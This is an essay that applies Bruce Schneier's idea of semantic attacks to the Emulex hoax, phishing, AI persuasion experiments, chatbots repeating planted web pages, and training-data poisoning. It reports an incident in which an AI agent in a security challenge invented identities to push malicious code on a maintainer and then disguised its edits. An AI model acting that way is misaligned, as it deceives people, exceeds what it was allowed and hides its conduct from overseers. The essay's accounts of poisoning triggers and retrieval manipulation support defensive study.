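# Semantic attacks: Bruce Schneier's idea applied to AI disinformation and manipulated AI agents

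## What did Schneier mean by a semantic attack?

A semantic attack works through the meaning that a person or a system gives to content, while the equipment and software run as designed. A forged press release or a web page that imitates a bank's can be a semantic attack. The term comes from a scheme that Martin Libicki, an analyst at the US National Defense University, drew up in 1994 while thinking about future warfare. The scheme also includes physical attacks, on computers, wires and electronics, and syntactic attacks, on the operating logic of computers and networks, such as exploiting a software bug. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, adopted the scheme in October 2000 in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram, and predicted that semantic attacks would soon be more serious than the other two. Neither man was writing about today's chatbots or AI-made disinformation, so applying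 the scheme to them extends what Schneier argued in 2000.

### The Emulex hoax

Schneier (2000) opened his essay with a stock fraud that was then seven weeks old. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student in California, had sold 3,000 borrowed shares of Emulex, a maker of computer network components, at about $80 each. He hoped to buy them back for less, but by 24 August the price was above $113 and he was down more than $97,000, according to the SEC (2000), the US stock-market regulator. That evening he e-mailed a fake press release in Emulex's name to Internet Wire, a recent employer of his that distributes press releases to news services. He wrote that the chief executive had resigned, that Emulex would revise a reported profit to a loss, and that the SEC was investigating its accounts.

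Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning, as trading began. Schneier reports that the shares fell 61 percent, from $113 to $43, losing $2.54 billion of market value and regaining it within hours. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) puts the loss at $2.2 billion because it counts from $103.94, the price when a large news service picked up the story. Most of the fall came after that. For the first 43 minutes the release was on Internet Wire and a number of websites, and the shares slipped by about $9. At 10:13 Bloomberg sent much of the text to trading desks around the world, as Berlo and Worrell (2002) recount in *Emulex, Incorporated*, a case study from the University of Notre Dame's business school. Traders were now reading the same words from Jakob's release in a source they trusted, and in the next 16 minutes 2.3 million shares changed hands and the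 price fell by almost $61.

Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex had denied everything, and the shares closed that day at $105.75. The rebound did not help anyone who had already sold, because regulations barred the exchange from cancelling trades made before the halt, according to CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000). Schneier wrote, without giving figures, that the people who lost most had preprogrammed sell orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a share falls to a set price. Such orders depend only on the price, so the collapse triggered them even though their owners may never have seen the press release that caused it.

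Jakob was briefly $241,000 ahead. The FBI arrested him on 31 August, six days after the hoax, according to *FBI nabs Emulex suspect* (Richtmyer, 2000). Schneier wrongly says he was caught in less than 24 hours. A judge later sent Jakob to prison for 44 months.

### Three waves

Schneier presented the hoax as the start of a third wave of network attacks. The first wave was physical attacks, such as those that sever a cable or disable a power supply. The Internet's engineers responded with redundancy and with protocols that do not depend on any one computer, and Schneier thought people largely knew how to solve these problems. The second wave, syntactic attacks, had occupied the profession for decades. These attacks exploit bugs in software or faults in cryptographic protocols, or flood a server with traffic to knock it offline. Schneier did not consider this problem solved, but he hoped that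 detecting intrusions and responding to them would provide some security. He defined the third wave, semantic attacks, as "attacks that target the way we, as humans ...", and he had no standard defence to offer against them.

Schneier's most everyday example is a recipe for "Swedish Lemon Angels", which the magicians Penn and Teller printed in their book *How to Play With Your Food*. Anyone who follows it mixes five teaspoons of baking soda with a cup of fresh lemon juice, and the mixture erupts all over the kitchen. Penn and Teller advised readers to leave the book open at that page or sneak a photocopy into a friend's kitchen. Schneier remarked that it is much easier to put the recipe on a cooking website and wait for search engines to index it. No part of this process malfunctions, since the site displays the page, the search engine finds it, and the cook reads it correctly.

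Schneier considered semantic attacks an old problem. People have fallen for hoaxes and bad statistics for as long as media have existed, but networks made these faster and cheaper to spread and let one anonymous person reach a vast audience. Richard Walker, the SEC's director of enforcement, similarly said that one person with a home computer could now carry out in a few minutes a stock fraud that had once taken a network of promoters, banks of telephones and several months.

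Schneier also worried about changes to old information. In 2000 he knew of no case in which someone had broken into a newspaper's archive and rewritten a story, and of no newspaper that checked its archive for such changes. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) describes a similar attack from September 2001, in which an intruder edited a Reuters article on Yahoo's news site so that a programmer facing criminal charges appeared to face the death penalty.

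### Libicki's deceived machines

Schneier credited the three categories to Libicki, but Libicki had a different victim in mind, the software agent. In *The Mesh and the Net*, Libicki (1994) ranked physical, syntactic and semantic attacks in descending order of risk "as casually observed", but added that the reverse might be true in practice. This was because he expected networks full of intelligent agents, programs that would negotiate on their owners' behalf. For example, a borrower's program would put a loan request to a thousand banks, and the banks' programs would reply with questions and conditions. The danger was that somebody would insert false statements into these exchanges and pass them off as real.

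In one of Libicki's scenarios, a fraudster invents a flood of loan applicants who all want their money paid into accounts at the "People's Bank of the Third World", which is not on the list of registered banks. The lending program detects the demand and relaxes its rule on unlisted banks to win the business. Thousands of other lenders' programs respond to the same traffic in the same way, and within seconds a front for illicit arms transfers has real assets, without the fraudster having to break into anything. Libicki traced the weakness to learning, because a program that adjusts to experience will also adjust to a flood of false experience.

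A year later, Libicki (1995) gave the clearest definition of the term in *What Is Information Warfare?*. A system under semantic attack runs, and its users think it is running correctly, but it will "generate answers at variance with reality". Hacker warfare, by contrast, makes systems fail and stop. His example was a health server that polls doctors for case histories and constantly updates its estimates of how well drugs and treatments work. An attacker sends it bad data that disparages one remedy or invents successes for another. The server gives wrong advice because it calculates correctly from false data. In the 1994 version of the example, false cases make a drug appear to have fewer side effects than it does, so doctors prescribe more of it, patients suffer the side effects, and the medical network loses its credibility.

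Libicki was not very alarmed in 1995. He classed semantic attack as "cyberwarfare", which he called a grab bag of futuristic scenarios, and noted that few such servers existed. He expected that by the time they did, people would have worked out safeguards: digital signatures against impostors, and enough human oversight to catch data that a computer would accept but a person would reject. This seems inconsistent with his remark, one paragraph earlier, that fraud in cyberspace can happen faster than human overseers can detect it.

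Schneier moved the target from the machine to the reader, as Cybenko and colleagues noted when they compared the two definitions. But he wrote that semantic attacks are even more serious against computers, because a program takes in far less information than a person would when making the same decision. It cannot request the corroboration that people instinctively rely on, and it often cannot work out what would count as corroboration. He asked what false inputs might do to air traffic control, industrial control computers, cars that steer themselves, and the databases behind the Nasdaq. *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, the version of the essay he wrote for the news site ZDNet, puts this passage under its own heading, "Fooling computers".

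His definition, read strictly, excludes those cases because it mentions only humans. The broader wording, in which a person or a system gives meaning to content, covers both Libicki's server and Schneier's investors. Some attacks also belong to both categories. Schneier suggested that someone could fake a bestseller by changing a few numbers in booksellers' databases, which would probably require a syntactic attack to get in and then have a semantic effect. The Emulex case is mixed evidence on whether computers are worse off than people, because the automatic sell orders had no way to check the story, but Bloomberg's editors also failed to check it when they could have.

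### Would a signature have stopped it?

Schneier warned readers not to assume that the "cryptographic magic wands" of digital signatures, authentication and integrity would stop semantic attacks. A digital signature is a code attached to a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. It shows whose key signed the message and that nobody has altered the text since. Schneier wrote that "only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people," and he objected that these tools solve a mathematical problem when the weakness lies with people.

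The Emulex hoax is an awkward case for that argument because it was mostly forgery, which digital signatures can catch. In *Too efficient communications*, a column from the following month, Bradner (2000) pointed out that news services could refuse every press release without a digital signature. The software was already available, and Bradner reckoned that using it would cost far less than the hoax might cost Internet Wire. If Internet Wire had required Emulex's own signature, Jakob's e-mail would have failed the check.

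The details of the hoax make authentication harder than it sounds. Jakob posed as a public-relations firm, "Porter and Smith PR", acting for Emulex. A valid signature from Porter and Smith would have proved only that the firm had sent the message, so Internet Wire would also have needed a list of the firms entitled to speak for Emulex. Jakob also knew Internet Wire's office routine. Richtmyer reported that, according to prosecutors, his e-mail used the company's own procedural language and assured the staff that the sales department had already reviewed the matter. Even a cryptographic check offers little protection if employees will skip it when given that kind of assurance.

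A telephone call would also have exposed the hoax. Internet Wire's policy was to call and verify, but its spokesman could not say whether anyone had, and Emulex said that nobody did, according to CNNfn. Jakob had put a genuine Emulex contact name and number on the release. But the release arrived late on Thursday evening and went out at 6:30 a.m. California time, half an hour before Emulex's executives began to arrive at work. A proper check would probably have meant holding the story, and Internet Wire was the smallest of three competing services. Bloomberg had less excuse, because it picked up the story at 7:13, after executives had begun to arrive. *Internet Wire Increasing Security Following Hoax* (Sutel, 2000) reported that Dow Jones planned to verify independently every story that came from Internet Wire, and that Internet Wire promised more thorough checks, especially of releases submitted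 overnight.

All of these measures concern who is speaking, so they do nothing about someone who lies under his own name. A real chief executive can sign a false earnings statement. The Lemon Angels recipe would still erupt if it carried Penn and Teller's verified signatures. A registered doctor can send invented patients to Libicki's health server, and if someone tricks a sensor into registering an earthquake, it will transmit the false reading unaltered. Libicki had seen another gap in 1994, which is that a thief with a stolen password can sign as its owner. Schneier was therefore right that signatures are not enough, though his lead example demonstrates this poorly. Bradner, though confident in the technology, ended by conceding that gullibility has no easy technical solution.

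### From fake addresses to phishing

A few months later, Schneier received a better example, an e-mail inviting him to read breaking news at CNN. The link, which Schneier (2001) analyzed, began with CNN's domain name, followed by a phrase about breaking news, an @ sign and a string of numbers. Under the web's rules, everything before the @ is a user name, a feature that real addresses rarely use. The browser connects to whatever comes after it, in this case a machine at MIT where a student had put up a fake page. The browser handled the address correctly. According to *Foil Semantic Attacks*, advice written for programmers, the defining feature of a semantic attack is that the attacker fools the victim while the system "is working exactly as it was designed to do".

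Schneier saw at once that criminals could use such an address to send people to a look-alike site that collects their passwords. By December 2003 he was getting emails that tried this. His newspaper column *Are you sophisticated enough to recognize an Internet scam?* (Schneier, 2003) describes messages that imitated PayPal's and led to a fake PayPal page that asked for his password, a technique now called phishing. In the column he refers to "what I have named 'semantic attacks'", although Libicki had used the phrase in 1994 and Schneier had credited him in 2000. He also misdates the Emulex hoax to 1999.

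Schneier's argument had changed little. He repeated his warning about computers, now applying it to the growing number of sensors on the Internet that somebody might feed with bad data. His remedy, more specific than before, was education, experience and scepticism, which he thought too many Internet users lacked. That is a lot to ask of someone looking at a deceptive address, because the trick depends on a rule that most users do not know, as he had said himself in 2001.

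### Dartmouth's countermeasures

Between 2001 and 2003, the Semantic Hacking Project at Dartmouth College looked for defences that did not rely solely on readers' scepticism. Cybenko and colleagues preferred the term "cognitive hacking" for attacks that succeed only if they change what users perceive and do. They wanted tools that could detect misinformation before anyone acted on it.

One of the main cases was NEI Webworld, a bankrupt company. In November 1999, two UCLA graduate students and an associate bought nearly all of its shares at 5 to 17 cents each. They then posted more than 500 messages on Internet boards under many names, announcing a takeover and posing as an interested buyer. The price rose from 13 cents to more than $15 in less than a day, then fell to 25 cents between 9:45 and 10:14 one morning. By then the three had sold all their shares. They made $364,000, according to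 the SEC (1999).

The group sorted its countermeasures by whether a user has one source or several. With a single source, a user can authenticate it and score its past accuracy. A program can also compare a stream of information with its history or a forecast, as one might check a weather sensor against previous years, and raise an alarm if the deviation is large. The researchers saw that an attacker could evade this check through a series of small departures from the truth, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

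Their third idea for a single source came from a puzzle by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to find a number between one and a million, because each question halves the range and 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. If the person answering may lie up to *k* times, asking each question 2*k* + 1 times and taking the majority answer still finds the number. Allowing one lie therefore raises the count from 20 to 60, though cleverer methods need fewer. The researchers thought this might help in negotiations between a user and an information service. It would not have helped against Jakob's press release, because readers could not question it.

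When there are several sources, users can pool their ratings of each. Software can look for authors who share a writing style, or for messages that agree too closely, as an investigator might distrust witnesses who all remember the same details. The group also considered the "Byzantine generals" problem from distributed computing, in which honest participants must agree on one answer while dishonest ones send different messages to different people. But that problem assumes participants exchange messages under a fixed protocol, which message boards do not have.

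The project produced one working prototype, and it is doubtful that its ideas would have helped much in 1999. In *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (2025), Thompson and Guillory suggested that user ratings, an alarm on the sudden price movement and an analysis of writing style might each have exposed the NEI Webworld scheme. But the price moved because people were already buying, so the alarm would have come too late for many of them. The Dartmouth group said that style analysis does not work on short messages, and message-board posts tend to be short. The Emulex case shows that relying on many sources can also fail. By 10:30 that morning, an investor could have found the story at Bloomberg, Dow Jones and CBS MarketWatch, but all of them had it from the same e-mail.

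The Dartmouth group left misinformation aimed at autonomous agents, Libicki's original subject, to future work. Libicki's example in 1995 was a program that books flights and stores its owner's preference for an aisle seat at the back. Today's agents are built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text and also power chatbots. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, in a loop to carry out a task.

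## How far has AI strengthened semantic attacks on people?

AI has made semantic attacks on people cheaper to write and, in experiments, more persuasive. It is much less clear whether AI has helped them reach more people. A language model can write a false story at almost no cost, adapt it to each reader, defend it in conversation, and pose as hundreds of strangers who agree with it. Related systems make realistic pictures, audio and video. Mark Jakob carried out the Emulex hoax without any of these tools, using a single press release.

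### Cheap propaganda and invented people

In *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023), Schneier called generative AI "a tool uniquely suited to Internet-era propaganda", mainly because it made text cheaper to produce. Russia had tried to influence the 2016 US election through social media, and China and then Iran had joined in at later elections. Schneier expected the lower cost to bring in more countries. Officials from the US cybersecurity agencies had told a conference that they also expected "domestic actors" in 2024.

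Schneier thought that distributing propaganda was harder than writing it. A propagandist needs fake accounts to post the material and others to boost it, and platforms had become better at finding these accounts. Meta had just removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to a Chinese campaign, though the campaign began before ChatGPT. He thought AI might help with distribution too, through what the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calls persona bots. A persona bot posts about an invented daily life, joins interest groups, and only occasionally says something political. One bot has negligible influence, but Schneier thought that thousands or millions of them would have much more.

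The essay does not use the term "semantic attack", but persona bots fit the definition. The platform works as designed, while readers mistake one operator's accounts for strangers who agree. Persona bots also weaken a defence the Dartmouth group had proposed, software that looks for matching writing styles, because a language model can give each account its own style.

Schneier took his remedy from computer security, where researchers publish attack methods so that others can defend against them. Because Russia and China had a history of testing operations on smaller countries first, he wanted the US to catalogue the techniques that appeared in places like Taiwan, where a presidential candidate said a fake audio recording had defamed him. Such a catalogue would help more against reused methods than against new ones. Schneier also complained that the researchers who might compile it were facing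 harassment.

### After the 2024 elections

Many people feared that deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, would overwhelm the elections that 72 countries held in 2024. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, concluded in *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024) that the "death of truth" had not happened, at least not because of AI. They listed many fakes, including a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. AI-made hurricane pictures and celebrity endorsements also spread online. According to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), Schneier said on a podcast that such fakes "don't seem to have been determinative in any election that we're aware of".

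This is reassuring only about large effects. An election result cannot show how people would have voted without the fakes, so a shift of a point or less could easily have gone unnoticed. Schneier and Sanders wrote that it was unclear whether the fakes had any real effect. They gave more space to open uses of AI, such as the avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters for Takahiro Anno, an obscure candidate for governor of Tokyo who finished fifth out of 56.

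By February 2026, Schneier and Sanders were more concerned with volume. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes an arms race between people who use AI to write to their governments and officials who use AI to read what arrives. Their example of where this can lead is from 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on internet regulation. Broadband companies arranged for millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old student sent in millions of his own in favour, both using primitive software. Agencies could once dismiss mass campaigns because the comments were general, but AI can make each comment specific and detailed.

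The 2017 comments were a semantic attack because they misrepresented how many people held a view. AI-assisted comments often don't do this. Schneier and Sanders cite an estimate that AI helped write a fifth of public submissions to the US consumer-finance regulator in 2025. Many of these may have come from real people who meant what they sent, so an official can't measure semantic attacks just by counting AI-written comments.

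### How persuasive is AI?

Persuading people is different from deceiving them about a fact. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. Someone who comes to support a tax after a conversation may have heard a good argument, whereas someone who believes that Emulex's chief executive has resigned, when he has not, is mistaken about a fact. The largest AI experiments measure persuasion, because their questions are about policies and have no correct answer.

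*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the toughest human opponents so far. In its main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, and an AI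 raised it by 21 pence.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants also rated the slower AI as more human, so an operator who wants a persona bot to pass for a person may have to give up some of its advantage, though each bot would still match a champion debater.

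Tailoring a message to its reader appears to add little. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on more than 42,000 people. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message, but Simon notes that adapting the argument to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring, though in their experiment conversation was not much more persuasive than a single generic message either. An attacker may therefore gain less from personal data than many people assume, and may be able to persuade people without it.

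The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This seriously limits attempts to change a country's politics, but it matters less for a stock fraud, which needs to work for only a few minutes.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary life, with 3,160 people and a purpose-built chatbot. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.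 Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Their evidence is good for a hidden agenda in a general-purpose assistant but weaker for fake accounts, which can start the argument themselves. A one-point shift could also decide a very close vote if the owner of a popular chatbot pushed every user in the same direction. The deception in the experiment concerned the chatbot's purpose, and the researchers measured opinions about a policy rather than belief in a false statement.

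### Deceiving people about facts

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured false belief more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a language model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without most of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, so the truth had no clear advantage. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points.

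One participant started out 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and confidence fell to 10 percent. Corrections generally left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. But each correction came immediately, to someone who had just learned of the deception and was still paying attention, and few victims of real disinformation are corrected under those conditions.

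When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote the theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. An attacker would not give that instruction, so the protection has to come from the developer. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. GPT-4o still had some effect when told to be accurate. The fact-check rated only 6 percent of its claims in those conversations as clearly false, so a model can evidently lead people towards a false conclusion while saying mostly true things.

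In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. When nobody told them the correct answers, an AI that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for an AI that was always right. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-wrong AI only 21 percent of the time. Investors reading about Emulex at 10:15 had no such feedback, and many had sold by the time it came.

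In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the factual claims made in the conversations and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally persuasive. People whose partners made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, by Gausen (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, treats deception and persuasion as separate abilities and reports that AI systems beat humans at deception. AI's ability to deceive people who talk to it directly is therefore well established.

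### What has happened outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of visible results from AI persuasion, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now get hold of these models. Simon's explanation is that attention is scarce, and that getting somebody to listen is harder than making a good argument. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But a separate estimate by Chen and others, which Simon cites, puts the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. The text is almost free and most of the money goes on reaching people, which fits Simon's explanation.

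Hostile groups use AI. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions extremist recruiters, state-linked applicants for IT jobs who build false identities, and influence operations that produce content quickly in many languages. In October 2026, OpenAI described two such operations, one Russian and one Iranian, after banning the accounts behind them. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets.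 Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

This uneven record supports Schneier's view that distribution is the hard part. The mass-produced comments, which most resemble his persona bots, did worst. The operators did better when they went through an organisation or publication that readers might trust, as Jakob had done with Internet Wire and Bloomberg. OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT more easily than what audiences later believe, so we can't tell from its account how many people either campaign persuaded.

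American campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). Some of these advertisements used AI only in place of stock footage, which deceives nobody about anything important. Others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). Campaigns also tried AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts,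 now powered by AI* (2026). These text messages are the closest real-world use to the conversations in the experiments.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

In all these cases a person decided to deceive, but no one did in an incident at AISI in the summer of 2026. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of it at length. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several AI agents. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

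In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, where volunteer maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A human maintainer caught the code and refused it.

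Schneier read the instructions AISI had given the agents and concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. He calls this "genie behavior". In the terms of his 2000 essay, the agent attempted a semantic attack on a person to carry out a syntactic attack on software. The attack failed because a human looked at the code itself rather than at how many people seemed to support it.

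### Labels and signed media

One common proposal against AI fakes is to record where each piece of content came from. A camera or editing program can attach a digitally signed history to a picture, and an AI company can mark whatever its models produce. Schneier's objection to signatures in 2000 also applies here, because a record of origin cannot show whether the content is true. But it can expose lies about origin. For example, a reliable way to check who was speaking would have exposed the Biden robocall, because the deception depended on listeners believing the voice was Biden's.

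The Russian campaign would have been harder to stop with signatures. Genuine leaked documents do not usually carry a signature from the organisation they embarrass, so a missing signature would not have exposed the fakes. The front research centre could also have signed its own reports with valid signatures.

"Made with AI" labels have other weaknesses. The people with the most reason to mislead will leave them off, as most makers of the midterm videos did. Labels may not change minds even when they are present. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. A label also would not have helped in the conspiracy conversations where GPT-4o used mostly accurate claims, because those participants already knew they were talking to an AI.

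Checking people may do more against false voices than checking files. If a platform made sure that each account belonged to a different person, a thousand persona bots would become expensive to run, and the agent at AISI would have struggled to invent its supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such checks to become stricter as AI improves. However, honest users lose some of their anonymity, and an operator with enough money can still hire real people, as the Russians did in Latin America.

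## What happens when a chatbot believes a false page?

A chatbot that treats a false page as true will repeat the page's claims in its own words to anyone who asks about the subject. This largely spares propagandists the work of finding an audience, because the chatbot already has one. The page only has to contain false statements, like the invented case histories sent to Libicki's health server, and doesn't need to give the model any instructions.

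### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters, and ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. He put himself first, above some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to appear. Germain was testing a tip from Lily Ray, a specialist in search rankings, that a single article anywhere on the internet could change AI tools' answers.

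Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim. Some answers noted that it might be a joke, so Germain added "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while the tools seemed to take it more seriously. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was not fooled, according to the account Schneier quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* says Claude may just have been slower to pick up the page, and a single test cannot show whether that was the reason.

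Germain told the radio programme On Point in *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that the false answer lasted for weeks. Google's version changed shortly after he contacted the company. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take his title with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that this was mainly because other pages now mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, the system treated an article debunking the claim as evidence for it. Schneier warned in 2000 that a program often cannot determine what would corroborate a claim.

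Penn and Teller's recipe for Swedish Lemon Angels also needed only a web page and a search engine. But in 2000, a cook who found the page through a search would have read it herself. She could have seen whose site it was and compared it with the next result. In 2026, the chatbot reads the page for the user and repeats its claims. Anyone who saw Germain's own website calling him the champion might suspect bias, as he points out, but users lose that clue when Google makes the claim.

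Users can still check the links, if the answer has any, but Germain says that few people click on them and that the linked page sometimes does not contain the information. An analysis by the AI company Oumi found that 91 percent of AI Overviews were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56 percent of the correct ones, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Readers who check the links will therefore often fail to confirm a correct answer, so a failed check is weak evidence that the answer is false.

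Companies already use Germain's method for marketing. Gizmodo reports that a brand of cannabis gummies got AI to describe its products as "free from side effects", and that AI answers about Turkish hair-transplant clinics came straight from press releases. Germain also cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked to name the best product in a category. About 44 percent of the time, it relied on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Some of this is ordinary boasting, but it becomes deceptive when a chatbot presents it as an independent judgment.

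In May 2026 Google changed its spam policy to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as Search Engine Roundtable reported. Google says the change only clarified an existing rule. Germain found someone breaking the rule the same day.

### Retrieval and training

Germain's page reached the chatbots through retrieval, meaning they searched the web while answering and used what they found. Ticong (2026) describes the test this way in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. Schneier's title, *Poisoning AI Training Data*, is therefore the wrong label for this experiment. A model learns from training data over a long period before its public release, and its developer does not retrain it overnight to include a new blog post. Chatbots are inconsistent about when they search the web, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search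 the Web. So Why Don't They?*, so two people who ask similar questions may not both receive the planted claim.

The two routes differ most in how long the damage lasts. A page that works through retrieval takes effect within a day, but it does not change the model, so it stops working once its owner deletes it, the search system demotes it or better pages outrank it. A false document in the training data may take many months to have any effect, and the developer may filter it out first. If it gets through, deleting the original page will not help, because the document has already influenced the model's internal numbers. The effect can last until the developer corrects or replaces the model.

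In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the best-known test of attacking a model through its training data, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words.

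With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, while 100 documents did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of its training text. Many people had assumed instead that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

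The researchers planted a trigger, not a false belief, so the result does not show that 250 web pages could teach a model that a drug is safe. Nothing in ordinary text taught the model a different response to the trigger. A false claim about an invented hot-dog contest would also face no contrary text, but one about a well-known drug would have to compete with thousands of accurate documents.

### The Pravda network

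Competition between sources is also central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but attracts few human readers, so some researchers have suspected that its stories are meant for AI systems.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of 450 answers, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly. NewsGuard put each claim to them as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The average therefore reflects how chatbots respond to leading or malicious prompts more than what an ordinary user would see.

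In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in August 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found that chatbots repeated disinformation much less often. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5 percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. These references mostly appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers blamed such "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few good sources, and doubted that the network had successfully manipulated the models.

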